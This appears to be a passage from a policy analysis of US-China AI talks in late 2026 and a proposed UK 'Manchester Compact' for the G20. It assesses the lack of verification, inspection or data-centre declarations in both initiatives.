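Leaders have nevertheless shown more interest in advanced AI than they ever did in autonomous weapons. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026).

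US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and Chinese leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included this, according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, November 2026).

In these accounts, neither side made any commitment on verification, such as declaring its data centres, keeping records for the other or admitting inspectors. The incident channel could still be useful, because a verifier needs a way to ask about a suspicious result before treating it as cheating. But each side chooses what to report through the channel, and the other has no way to check those reports. The promise of human control resembles the CCW's guiding principles of 2019, which had not led to a treaty seven years later.

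On 30 November 2026 the UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Prime Minister Andy Burnham would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a wider agreement, the "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

The "independent checks" are the nearest thing to verification in either initiative. They could be tests of a company's models by outside experts, which would not show one government whether another was complying. They could also be inspections between states, but the announcement does not commit anyone to those, and no other country has to accept a British proposal. The G20 also works by consensus, so any member, including the United States, China and Russia, could block a proposal there.
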